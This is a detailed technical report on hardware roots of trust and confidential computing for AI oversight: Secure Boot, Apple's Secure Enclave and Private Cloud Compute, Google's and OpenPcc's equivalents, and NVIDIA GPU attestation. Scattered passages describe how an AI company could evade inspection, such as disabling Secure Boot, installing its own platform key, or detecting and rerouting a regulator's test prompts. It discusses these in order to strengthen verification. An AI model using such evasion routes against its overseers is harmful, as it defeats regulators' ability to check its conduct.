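The firmware that performs the checks can have flaws too. In October 2026 the maintainers of EDK II, the open-source code behind most makers' UEFI firmware, disclosed a flaw dating from 2008. It affected machines that load their operating system over the network, a routine way for companies to set up servers in bulk. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker had to reach the machine over the network during start-up and know its firmware build, but needed no password.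 In a lab, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled.

AI models at Google and Anthropic had found the flaw independently, in May and September. The affected package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, although TianoCore, the project behind EDK II, had ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. The corrected code is available, but each manufacturer has to build it into new firmware for each hardware model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

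### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Secure Boot needs maintenance even without an attack, because its certificates expire. Microsoft's 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026. In *Act now*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Chatterjee (2025) called their replacement the first large-scale global update of Secure Boot certificates. The update affected devices made between 2011 and late 2024, according to PC Perspective's *Updating The Expiring Secure Boot Certificates* (2026).

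The effect of expiry depended on what each certificate did. The key exchange certificate authorised changes to the forbidden list. CipherWatch's *Secure Boot Certificates Expire June 2026* (2026) explains that after it expired, a machine without a newer one could receive no more revocations. The certificate that signed the Windows bootloader expired in October, and machines without its replacement would not trust bootloader fixes issued after that. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* said that machines that missed the update would still boot but would gradually fall behind on protection.

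Microsoft could not complete the replacement alone, because a new key exchange key must be signed with the platform key, which the computer's maker normally controls. Most machines could get the new certificates through Windows Update, but some needed firmware from a maker that might no longer support them. By May 2026, the next phase depended more on whether that firmware was ready than on Windows, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot 2026*.

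Microsoft (2026), a log of announcements about the rollout, records that the January 2026 updates included the first group of machines in which Microsoft had high confidence. Microsoft published a guide for Windows servers in February and one for confidential virtual machines in May. The first certificates expired in June, when Microsoft also published guidance on Linux (24 June) and advice for people whose machines couldn't update (29 June). The log doesn't include a count of the machines that had made the change.

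A licensing scheme or treaty that relied on signed software would require the same work for as long as the hardware stayed in use. It would need to settle in advance who could sign a replacement key if the original signer went out of business or refused. It would also need chips with enough memory to store decades of revocations.

### What a remote party can learn

The NSA advises organisations to check, when a new machine arrives, that Secure Boot is on and enforcing, that the stores contain the expected certificates, and that none of these is a test key. It also advises them not to assume that a machine with a TPM or an encrypted disk has Secure Boot switched on.

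This advice suits an owner who wants the protection to work. An AI company trying to evade inspection could switch Secure Boot off, or install its own platform key and approve any software it liked, without a leaked key. To detect this, a regulator would need a TPM attestation that included the register recording the contents of the four stores.

Even a complete and accurate record would mainly show whose signatures the machine accepts. A signature identifies the signer and shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the file is free of vulnerabilities. GRUB had valid signatures both before and after its developers fixed the BootHole vulnerability. A standard Linux kernel with a valid signature will also run any training job, whether or not it is authorised.

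## Apple's Secure Enclave

Apple's Secure Enclave is a small separate processor built into the main chip of Apple's devices. Unlike the enclaves described so far, it is a permanent piece of hardware. It is far more restrictive than a server with Secure Boot because it runs only Apple's software and does a few fixed jobs, such as checking passcodes and matching faces. It protects keys and biometric data, but does not itself run or monitor large AI models.

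### A separate computer inside the chip

Apple introduced the Secure Enclave in 2013 with the A7 chip in the iPhone 5s. It is designed to keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker takes over the kernel on the main processor, according to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, part of its Platform Security guide. The main processor cannot access the Secure Enclave's memory, according to TU Graz's lecture slides *iOS Platform Security* (2026). The main processor and the Secure Enclave communicate through a mailbox.

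The Secure Enclave has a dedicated processor core, which helps prevent side-channel attacks that depend on running a malicious program on the same core as its target. The core runs sepOS, Apple's version of a very small kernel called L4. The Secure Enclave also has its own boot ROM (start-up code in read-only memory), a random number generator and cryptographic hardware. Pushing a chip outside its normal voltage or clock speed can make security checks fail, so monitoring circuits stop the Secure Enclave if either leaves the safe range.

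Each chip has a random key, the UID, fused into its silicon during manufacture. Since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave has generated this key itself, and Apple says that neither it nor its suppliers can obtain a copy. Even sepOS can't read the UID. It can have the cryptographic hardware encrypt or decrypt data with a key derived from the UID, but it receives only the result. Someone who moves an iPhone's storage chips to another phone therefore can't read the files on them.

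### How it starts

The main processor starts first. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain in which the main processor's boot ROM checks a bootloader called iBoot, and iBoot checks the kernel. Every stage needs Apple's signature, so an iPhone has nothing like the UEFI lists that a server's owner can edit. The Secure Enclave then starts as follows:

1. iBoot sets aside a region of the device's main memory for the Secure Enclave.
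2. The Secure Enclave's boot ROM generates a random key and sets up the Memory Protection Engine, which encrypts everything the Secure Enclave writes to that region. The next start-up uses a new key.
3. The main processor sends over a copy of sepOS.
4. The boot ROM copies sepOS into the protected memory and then checks its hash and signature. Because the copying comes first, the main processor can't swap the file after the check.
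5. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM hands control to sepOS. Otherwise it blocks all use of the Secure Enclave until the chip resets.

On the A10 and later chips, the boot ROM also locks the hash of sepOS into a dedicated register. The Secure Enclave therefore combines secure boot with measured boot.

### Altered and outdated memory

Encryption hides the contents of memory but doesn't always reveal tampering, so the Memory Protection Engine also stores an authentication tag for each block that the Secure Enclave writes. The tag is a short code that no one can calculate without the secret key. The engine checks the tag whenever the Secure Enclave reads the block. If the tag doesn't match, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts.

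An attacker with access to the memory chips could still copy a block and its tag, then put both back later. The old tag is genuine, so the check would succeed and the Secure Enclave would use outdated data, such as a setting the user had since changed.

The A11 and later chips prevent this by storing a one-off number with each block, changing it at every write and using it to calculate the tag. Since the attacker could restore the old number too, the engine protects the numbers with an integrity tree. Each level of the tree contains values calculated from the level below, and the top is stored in a small memory inside the Secure Enclave, where the attacker can't reach it. The engine updates the tree up to the top at every write and checks it up to the top at every read.

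Replay protection takes more work as the amount of memory grows. A tree that joined values in pairs would need three levels for eight blocks and 20 for a million. A small processor with a small region of memory can manage this, but TEEs that cover a large server's memory often lack replay protection.

### Tying keys to the software that booted

From the A10 onwards, the cryptographic hardware can derive a key from both the UID and the hash of sepOS. Suppose a phone's UID is 412 and its approved software has the measurement 639. The three-digit toy hash from the boot example turns this pair into the key 216. If someone alters the software so that its measurement becomes 600, the key becomes 177, which can't decrypt anything encrypted with 216. Because altered software produces the wrong key, this design doesn't need a key broker, like those described earlier, to decide whether to release one.

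Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* describes a broader version of this scheme that also measures other firmware. On Macs with Apple's own chips, the measurements also include the operating system and security settings, such as whether secure boot is on.

A genuine update also changes the measurement, which would lock users out of their files. To prevent this, before the device restarts, the hardware encrypts the data key again for the measurements expected after the update. If the new version's measurement were 705, the toy key would be 282, and the hardware would prepare a copy of the data key that 282 could decrypt. It can do this only while the current software has access to the data key, so altered software that has already lost access can't use the update process to regain it. Apple says some other systems make users switch off protection during firmware updates, which gives attackers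 a chance to tamper.

An AI developer could use the same idea to tie a model's weights to approved inference software, so an operator who altered the software would lose access to the weights.

### Unlocking a phone with a face

When someone looks at a locked iPhone, the camera system projects thousands of infrared dots onto their face and records depth maps and infrared images. It signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave. Apple's *Biometric security* explains that the camera randomises the order of these captures and uses a dot pattern specific to the device, which makes the input harder to fake.

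Neural networks protected by the Secure Enclave turn the images into a mathematical representation and compare it with the one stored when the user set up Face ID. On the A14 and later chips, these networks run in a secure mode on the main processor's neural-network hardware, and a controller clears that hardware at every switch between ordinary and secure tasks. The Secure Enclave discards the images as soon as it calculates the representation, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. The stored face data is encrypted, never leaves the phone and is not backed up.

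Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* explains that when the phone locks, the Secure Enclave encrypts the keys for the most sensitive files with another key, which it gives to its own Face ID subsystem. After a successful face match, the subsystem supplies that key to decrypt the file keys, and the phone unlocks. An app that requests a face check is notified only whether the check succeeded.

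The main processor receives each file key in encrypted form and passes it to a separate encryption engine between the storage and the main memory, so it never has a usable key. The engine decrypts the key internally and returns the readable file. The Secure Enclave and this engine share a temporary key, which travels over dedicated wires that no outside software can access. With Touch ID, the main processor also passes the fingerprint scan to the Secure Enclave but can't read it, because the sensor encrypts the scan.

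However, the main processor handles the decrypted files, so an attacker who controls the kernel of an unlocked phone could read them without obtaining a key.

After a restart, the user has to enter the passcode. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* says that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds and that an attacker has to make the guesses on the phone itself, because the calculation uses the phone's UID. Trying every combination of six lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. Trying all one million six-digit numbers would take only about 22 hours, so the Secure Enclave also imposes delays that increase to eight hours after the ninth wrong guess.

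In devices first released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip also counts passcode guesses. It increases the count before checking each guess, so an attacker shouldn't be able to avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong one. If the count exceeds the limit, the chip erases a secret needed to decrypt the files.

### Only Apple's code runs there

Third-party apps can use the Secure Enclave to create a key and sign data with it, but they can't run their own code inside it. Apple says it limits its security hardware to a few clearly defined functions to reduce the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can try to exploit.

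Apple knows in advance exactly what will run in the Secure Enclave and can design the hardware around it, which is a security advantage over TEEs that accept a customer's program. The makers of those TEEs have to assume that some customers will run faulty or malicious code, often on cores that several programs share. A confidential virtual machine also includes a whole operating system.

The disadvantage is that only Apple can add functions to the Secure Enclave. A hospital can't put its own diagnostic model there, and an auditor can't install a logger. Apple doesn't put every new function there either. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Apple Reveals How Secure Exclaves Shield Camera and Microphone Data* that HomeView and new iPhones use "exclaves", isolated areas of software on the main processor, to keep camera and microphone data for ambient sensing away from the main operating system.

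The closed model also concentrates trust in one company. With a confidential virtual machine, a verifier must trust the chip maker's hardware but can choose who reviews the program. Apple designs the Secure Enclave's hardware and both writes and signs its program. Some Apple services use keys tied to sepOS to check which version a device is running, so in those cases Apple is also the verifier.

Outsiders have also had trouble inspecting the code. In 2017 a hacker published what he claimed was a decryption key for the Secure Enclave's firmware, and MacRumors (2017) reported initial fears that the iPhone's security had been compromised. Such a key would reveal Apple's code rather than users' data.

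Most iPhone owners want protection from thieves and malware, so relying on Apple may be reasonable for them. It would be much less reasonable for a regulator investigating Apple. This problem applies to the company's AI servers, which also contain Secure Enclaves.

### Flaws in unchangeable boot code

A boot ROM can't be rewritten, which protects it from attackers but also prevents Apple from fixing flaws in it. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the main processor's boot ROM. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* lists the affected chips as the A5 to A11. The exploit required physical access to the device and let an attacker run their own code as it started. NVD's *CVE-2019-8900 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that a restart removed the changes and that data protected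 by the Secure Enclave remained inaccessible without the user's PIN or fingerprint. CERT/CC concluded that only replacing the device guaranteed protection.

In June 2026, after coordinating with Apple, the security firm Paradigm Shift disclosed a similar flaw in the A12 and A13 and in two Apple Watch chips (Mendes, 2026, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*). Exploiting it also requires physical access and lets an attacker start unsigned software on the main processor. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reported that affected devices will always have the flaw, while the A14 and later chips appear to be safe from this attack. The researchers did not compromise the Secure Enclave, but warned that control of the main boot ROM could open new ways to attack it.

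The Secure Enclave's own boot ROM also cannot be updated, and in 2020 news reports described an alleged unpatchable flaw in the Secure Enclave too. Apple has responded to this kind of risk by making later chips less dependent on any single piece of boot code.

From the A12 onwards, Apple limits what an attacker can reach through the special modes for repairing a device's software. The main boot ROM sets a hardware flag before it enters the mode that both exploits use, and Apple says nothing can clear the flag once it is set. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that when this flag is set, the Secure Enclave's boot ROM blocks access to data protected by the user's passcode. This should also limit the damage from the 2026 flaw.

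The A13 added a Boot Monitor, separate hardware that measures the Secure Enclave's software without relying on the boot ROM. At start-up, the Secure Enclave can run only its boot ROM. When the boot ROM sends a request to start sepOS, the Boot Monitor resets the processor, hashes sepOS and only then allows it to run. It repeats this for any code loaded later and sends the final hash to the hardware that derives the keys. Even if an attacker exploited a flaw in the boot ROM to load altered software, that software should still get the wrong keys.

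The owner of a vulnerable iPhone can buy a newer one, but a regulator that relied on thousands of AI chips with a similar flaw would have to persuade their operator to replace them. An operator with something to hide would have little reason to agree, since it already has the physical access needed to exploit the flaw.

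## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple announced it in June 2024 and built it around the same security features as the iPhone, including signed software and a Secure Enclave. A public log lists every version of the server software that an Apple device will accept, so outsiders can examine the software without seeing anyone's prompts. Since June 2026 part of the service has run on Google's servers.

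### From the phone to the server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, describes how an ordinary AI service could leak users' prompts by accident, because it has to decrypt them to answer them. Staff troubleshooting a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, might log thousands of prompts, and an administrator making an emergency backup might copy users' data. A company's promise not to keep any data doesn't prevent such mistakes, and outsiders can't detect them.

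Apple therefore designed its own servers, with its own chips and a reduced version of the iPhone and Mac operating system. Each server boots the way an iPhone does, checking Apple's signature at every stage. It then runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server. The Secure Enclave loads this list, and nothing can change it while the server is running.

Apple set five requirements for the system:

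| Requirement | What it means | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request, then keeps none of it | Deletion after each request, new disk encryption keys at each restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy doesn't depend on equipment outside the protected servers | Encryption from the phone to the server, signed code only |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't bypass the protections, even in an emergency | No remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
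| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pursue one user without attacking the whole system | Anonymous credentials, an outside relay, a limited set of servers for each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the promises against the software in use | A public log and published software |

The server still has to report errors and performance, but Apple allows only logs and metrics whose format it has specified and reviewed in advance. Apple also regularly restarts the processes that handle user data, in case a bug has left some of that data in memory.

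Trail of Bits, a security company, pointed out in its commentary on the design, *PCC* (2024), that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the system solely to answer requests. If Apple trained models on the data, the models would retain some of it. Apple's post mentions only answering requests.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks their iPhone to summarise a long email thread, and the phone's own model isn't capable enough.

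1. The phone asks for available servers. It sends no information that identifies the user, only what the load balancer needs to find the right model and a single-use credential. Apple signs these credentials without seeing them, so it can later recognise a valid one but can't tell which phone it came from.
2. This traffic passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
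3. The load balancer offers a small set of servers. The phone checks each one's certificate and attestation, and compares the measurement with the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request and makes the key available only to the servers that passed. The relay and the load balancer carry the request but can't read it.
5. One of the servers decrypts the request with a private key that its Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying. Before handling user data, the server has already entered a restricted mode that blocks administrative and debugging commands.
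6. The model writes the summary, and the server returns it and deletes the request.

If a server fails the checks in the third step, the phone doesn't send it the emails. This is the client check described earlier, and Apple's devices perform it automatically.

### Protection against targeting one user

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might break into a server and read the data it is processing. The anonymous credentials and the relay are meant to prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to that server.

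For example, suppose there are 1,000 servers, each phone encrypts its request for 10 of them, and the load balancer picks those 10 at random. (These numbers are invented, and Apple's load balancer actually favours servers that are likely to be free.) An attacker who controls one server has a 1% chance of being able to decrypt any given request. To have a 50% chance, the attacker would need to control about 67 servers. Breaking into that many without anyone noticing would be much harder than breaking into one.

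An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could make it offer the compromised server more often. The load balancer still couldn't tell users apart, so the attacker would have to steer all users toward that server, and Apple says statistical checks on the load balancer's choices could reveal the pattern.

### How the public log works

The log is append-only, so Apple can add a release but can't remove one without detection. A simplified version could keep a summary value that starts at 0 and is updated with each new release by the same rule as the boot register. With the three-digit toy hash, releases with the measurements 639, 705 and 318 produce the summaries 444, 274 and 617. A researcher who saved 274 after the second release can later combine it with 318 and confirm that the result is 617. If Apple had deleted the second release, the summary would be 887 and the researcher would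 notice. Real logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so a phone can check one entry without downloading the rest.

Apple could in principle also show some users a different log. Users could detect this by comparing summaries of the log, or an independent organisation could sign the log so that only one version was accepted. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to PCC, calls for an independent log operator in its design.

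The log contains only measurements of the software. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of each entry, or sooner if a relevant update comes out, so it could use a release to answer requests for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple can't later substitute a harmless version, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match the log entry, but outsiders may discover a bad release only after it has done damage.

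### What researchers can check

In October 2024 Apple released a virtual research environment, which runs the server software, with some changes to the kernel and start-up process, on an ordinary Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can use it to verify the log, inspect each release, modify the software and send it test prompts. The environment comes with demonstration models, so it is more useful for studying how the software handles a prompt than how Apple's production models answer.

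Apple also published the source code of some components, including those that create and check attestations and the one that filters outgoing logs. Researchers can read the rest only as compiled programs, which takes much more work, and they can't rebuild a whole release from source to confirm that the published code matches the compiled programs.

Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a public record of one flaw, states that an attacker with a privileged network position might have been able to obtain sensitive information. Apple has fixed the flaw, and Cyber Security News reports that the researcher who found it received $150,000. Before the fix, phones would have accepted the faulty release because Apple had listed it in the log.

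### What they have to take from Apple

An attestation from one of Apple's own servers is only as reliable as the certificate behind it, which Apple issues. If Apple gave a certificate to a machine that reported false measurements, phones would send it prompts and the log would look normal. A government could try to compel Apple to issue such a certificate.

To prevent hardware tampering, Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it at the factory. It inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. According to the system description that accompanies Apple's published audits, each server must pass five checks, and staff from three separate teams must take part, before it gets a certificate.

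An outside auditor examines these controls, and Apple publishes a report every quarter. In the report for the year to April 2026, the auditor found the controls effective. This is useful evidence that certificates go only to genuine servers, but the auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

The audit also doesn't reduce the number of things Apple controls. Apple controls the chips and the server software, runs the log, and writes the iPhone software that performs the checks, so an iPhone with changed software could skip them. *OpenPcc* objects that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. A regulator investigating Apple would already face this problem with the Secure Enclave.

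### Google's servers and Google's technology

In June 2026 Apple announced that it had built its new generation of AI models with the technology behind Google's Gemini models, and that the most demanding requests would run in Google Cloud. Apple also continues to use its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the Google Cloud servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

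In 2026, another company's servers, with other companies' chips, began to process PCC requests. Apple called this its first use of third-party data centres for PCC, but its system description shows that it was already renting space for PCC in buildings run by other companies, including Equinix and Digital Realty. The auditor did not test those companies' physical security.

Using Google hardware strengthens Apple's trust argument in one respect, because the attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. If that works as described, neither Apple nor Google could forge a complete attestation alone. However, users now depend on more companies' hardware and firmware, and Google has physical access to the machines. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service to make it harder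 to slip in a compromised machine.

Unlike most customers who rent confidential virtual machines, Apple includes the host's software in the trusted computing base, partly because a hostile host might extract secrets through side channels. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Google and Apple developed open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect this layer. Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented the reasoning at an industry summit. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Krstić ranked cloud AI services on a four-level scale. The lowest level relies on company policy, and the highest requires protection against sophisticated side channels and supply-chain tampering. Apple wrote the scale, and the criteria closely match PCC's features.

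Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, wherever the server is. Using Gemini technology to build a model doesn't give Google access to the prompts, because the model runs inside software that Apple has approved.

According to the June announcement, the Google servers would gradually reach the full set of protections over a summer preview period, and an updated security guide was due later in 2026. The announcement gives far less detail about these servers than Apple has published about its own, so outsiders need the guide to judge the Google servers.

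Third-party apps are also starting to use PCC. Scott (2026) reported in September that the meeting assistant Hedy AI had begun to offer it as an option. PCC can't control what such an app does with the data on the phone, and it doesn't protect requests that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, passes to ChatGPT.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and Meta has one for WhatsApp. Google's service runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Its first uses included suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings, according to the launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*. The Hacker News (2025) lists protections that resemble Apple's, including encrypted memory, anonymous tokens, relays run by other companies and no remote login on the AI chips.

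At first, outsiders could inspect much less of Google's system than of PCC. Google had commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group and, according to its technical brief, left deeper independent verification for later. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025. They studied the architecture and examined selected components in more detail, such as the relay and the transparency log. The full report, NCC Group (2025), lists these components.

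The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy. The finding shows the value of giving experts access, but a review covers only the version they examined, so users can't tell from it whether Google has changed the software since.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check that the software is genuine before they send personal data. *OpenPcc* had criticised Google in June for publishing neither code nor compiled programs, and the new record partly answers that criticism. It shows when the software changes, but outsiders also need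 the software itself to find out what it does.

Google also plans to let its assistant remember information between sessions. Previously, the service erased everything after each task. The stored data will be encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and an enclave will temporarily decrypt what it needs. Reviewers will have to check how the service stores and deletes memories as well as how it handles a single request.

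### OpenPcc

Apple's original design requires Apple's chips, so other companies can't adopt it. *OpenPcc* describes a system that runs on hardware anyone can buy, in this case an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. (An open-source framework called OpenPCC, which InfoQ (2025) mentioned months earlier, appears to be a separate project.)

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine connected to the GPU. As in the NIST prototype, Intel's attestation service signs a token, but here the token covers both the CPU and the GPU. The user's software checks the token before sending a prompt. Users therefore have to trust Intel and NVIDIA, rather than the company running the model, to vouch for the hardware.

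The test used a small model, Llama-3 8B, on one server. It compared the protected system with the same setup without encryption or attestation, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Protection increased the time before the first word of the answer by a median of 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single short prompt, where the model has so little work to do that fixed overhead matters more. Protection also reduced the speed of the rest of the answer by a median of 3.78%.

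Obtaining a new attestation took about two seconds, but one attestation can serve many requests. If n requests share it, the average cost per request in milliseconds is:

2,032 / n + 1.53

The second term is the time the user's software takes to check the token. The overhead is about 22 milliseconds at 100 requests and under 4 at 1,000.

The comparison doesn't measure the slowdown from routing requests through a gateway, because the unprotected version also used one. With the longest prompts and 64 simultaneous requests, the gateway setup reduced each user's speed from 63 to 26 tokens (pieces of words) per second, a much larger drop than encryption caused. The comparison is fair because most commercial services need some kind of gateway, but the percentages don't include the full slowdown from moving a model from a single machine to this system.

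The paper's comparison table gives OpenPcc full marks on all seven criteria, including user anonymity and reproducible builds. According to its future work section, the prototype has no privacy relay, reproducible system image or transparency log. The gateway can therefore see users' internet addresses, and outsiders can't yet match the running system to its source code. The prototype also accepts processors that report their firmware as out of date, which could include versions with known flaws.

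The three systems compare as follows on what an outsider can inspect:

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | OpenPcc prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of versions | Yes | Yes, reported in September 2026 | Not built |
| Software | Compiled releases and some source code | None published as of June 2026, according to *OpenPcc* | Source code, but no reproducible system image |
| Outside checks | Audits of server certification, bounties for researchers | NCC Group's review and a published audit | None described in the paper |
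| Makers of the attested hardware | Apple on its own servers; Intel, NVIDIA and Google in Google Cloud | AMD and Google | Intel and NVIDIA |

### How a regulator could use a public log

Suppose a law required AI services to run a filter that blocks instructions for making biological weapons. With a log like Apple's, a regulator could download each new release, run it in a research environment and confirm that every prompt passes through the filter, without seeing any real prompts. If the company removed the filter, the new version would have to appear in the log, or users' devices wouldn't connect to it. The regulator would probably want the software before release, because a 90-day delay is too long for a safety rule.

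The regulator might also want to know how often the filter blocks a request. The company could add that count to the approved metrics, and researchers could check the published software to confirm that it sends no prompts out of the server along with the count.

Protection against targeting could make the regulator's tests more reliable. A company that recognised an inspector's account could route the inspector's requests to compliant servers and treat ordinary users differently. This is much harder if the load balancer can't identify the sender, although the software might still detect a test from the prompt's wording.

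Like other client checks, this kind of log can't stop a secret training run, and it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

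## NVIDIA Confidential Computing

NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. AI workloads need this in addition to a protected main processor, because the model's weights and each user's prompt have to go into the GPU's own memory. The GPU also runs its own firmware, and in ordinary use the host's administrators can read its memory and change its settings. The Google servers in Apple's service and the OpenPcc prototype both pair an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs.

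### Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

NVIDIA's GPUs can't protect a workload on their own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the server also needs a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends the SEV-SNP version of SEV. TDX and SEV-SNP both create confidential virtual machines, each with its own encryption key, but different components enforce the isolation.

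TDX enforces isolation through the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs. The module runs on the main processor in a special mode that the hypervisor can't enter. The hypervisor still controls when a confidential virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it can change the machine's protected memory only through the module, which rejects requests that would break the isolation.

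On AMD chips, a small separate processor called the AMD Secure Processor manages the encryption keys and measures each virtual machine at launch. The main processor cores check a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and stop the hypervisor from writing to blocks it doesn't own. Earlier versions of AMD's SEV encrypted memory but had no such table, so a hostile hypervisor could replace a block with an old copy.

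AMD's and Intel's reports also differ. AMD's contains a single measurement, taken at launch. Intel's contains a launch measurement and four registers that software in the virtual machine can extend later, by the same rule as the boot register, so a TDX report can also cover a kernel and applications that load after launch. On AMD machines, developers often get a similar record by adding a software TPM to the virtual machine. AMD's Secure Processor normally signs its report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and its firmware version, while an SGX enclave written by Intel signs the TDX report for outside verifiers.

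### How a GPU joins the virtual machine

NVIDIA has published only an outline of what happens inside the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by monitoring NVIDIA's open-source drivers and comparing their behaviour with its patents. The researchers work at IBM and Ohio State University. A confidential session with a GPU runs roughly like this:

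1. An administrator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect the next time the GPU resets.
2. A small security processor in the GPU starts from code in read-only memory and checks the signature on its own firmware. It then checks the first firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. NVIDIA signs all of this firmware, so neither the operator nor the customer can substitute their own.
3. The GPU closes most of its memory to the host and hides most of the control registers that administrators normally use to operate it.
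4. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties calculate the same secret without sending it. They use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. The virtual machine requests an attestation report, which contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings. It checks the signature and certificates, then compares the records with the values NVIDIA has published for that version.
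6. If everything matches, the checking software marks the GPU as ready and the driver starts accepting work.
7. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory.

The key that signs the GPU's attestation report comes from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different key, as in Apple's Secure Enclave.

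NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a model's owner can require acceptable reports from both the processor and the GPU before the broker releases the key. The release otherwise works as in the NIST prototype. An attestation service checks the reports and can pass each one to Intel's or NVIDIA's verification service. According to NVIDIA's list of the evidence involved, the attestation service also compares the virtual machine's image and launch settings with approved values.

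A verifier also needs to know that the processor and GPU are working together. A valid GPU report could come from a GPU in another building, since an operator can forward the verifier's random number anywhere. Software in the virtual machine links the two chips. The processor's report shows that the machine started with a particular driver and checking program, and this driver shares its session keys only with the GPU that the program checked. The verifier can therefore trust this link only as far as it trusts the processor's report. Someone who had extracted a processor's attestation key, for instance by physically attacking its memory, could forge a report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist and attach a report from a genuine GPU.

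### What is encrypted and what is only isolated

When a user sends a prompt to a model on such a server, the prompt arrives encrypted over the internet, and the virtual machine decrypts it into memory that the main processor protects. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver encrypts the prompt again and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it in its own protected memory. The answer returns the same way.

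Each of these messages has an authentication tag that reveals tampering. The driver and the GPU also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message fails the check if the host sends it again.

Inside an H100, the weights and prompts are in plaintext. Gu and colleagues, who studied the security, say that the GPU needs plaintext in its memory to work on it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe data as encrypted in GPU memory too, but they tested speed and took the security for granted. Isolation protects the GPU's memory. The host can't address it, and the memory chips are in the same sealed package as the GPU's processor. Opening the package to probe the connections would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip. NVIDIA doesn't promise to prevent such sophisticated physical attacks.

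The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper GPU, has its memory chips outside the package, where someone could tap the wires more easily. NVIDIA's release notes state that this model does encrypt the traffic to its memory (NVIDIA, 2025).

### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest models don't fit in a single GPU, so confidential mode is much more useful if it works across several. NVIDIA has added this in stages:

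| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers as of mid-2026 | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
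| Main processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's Vera |

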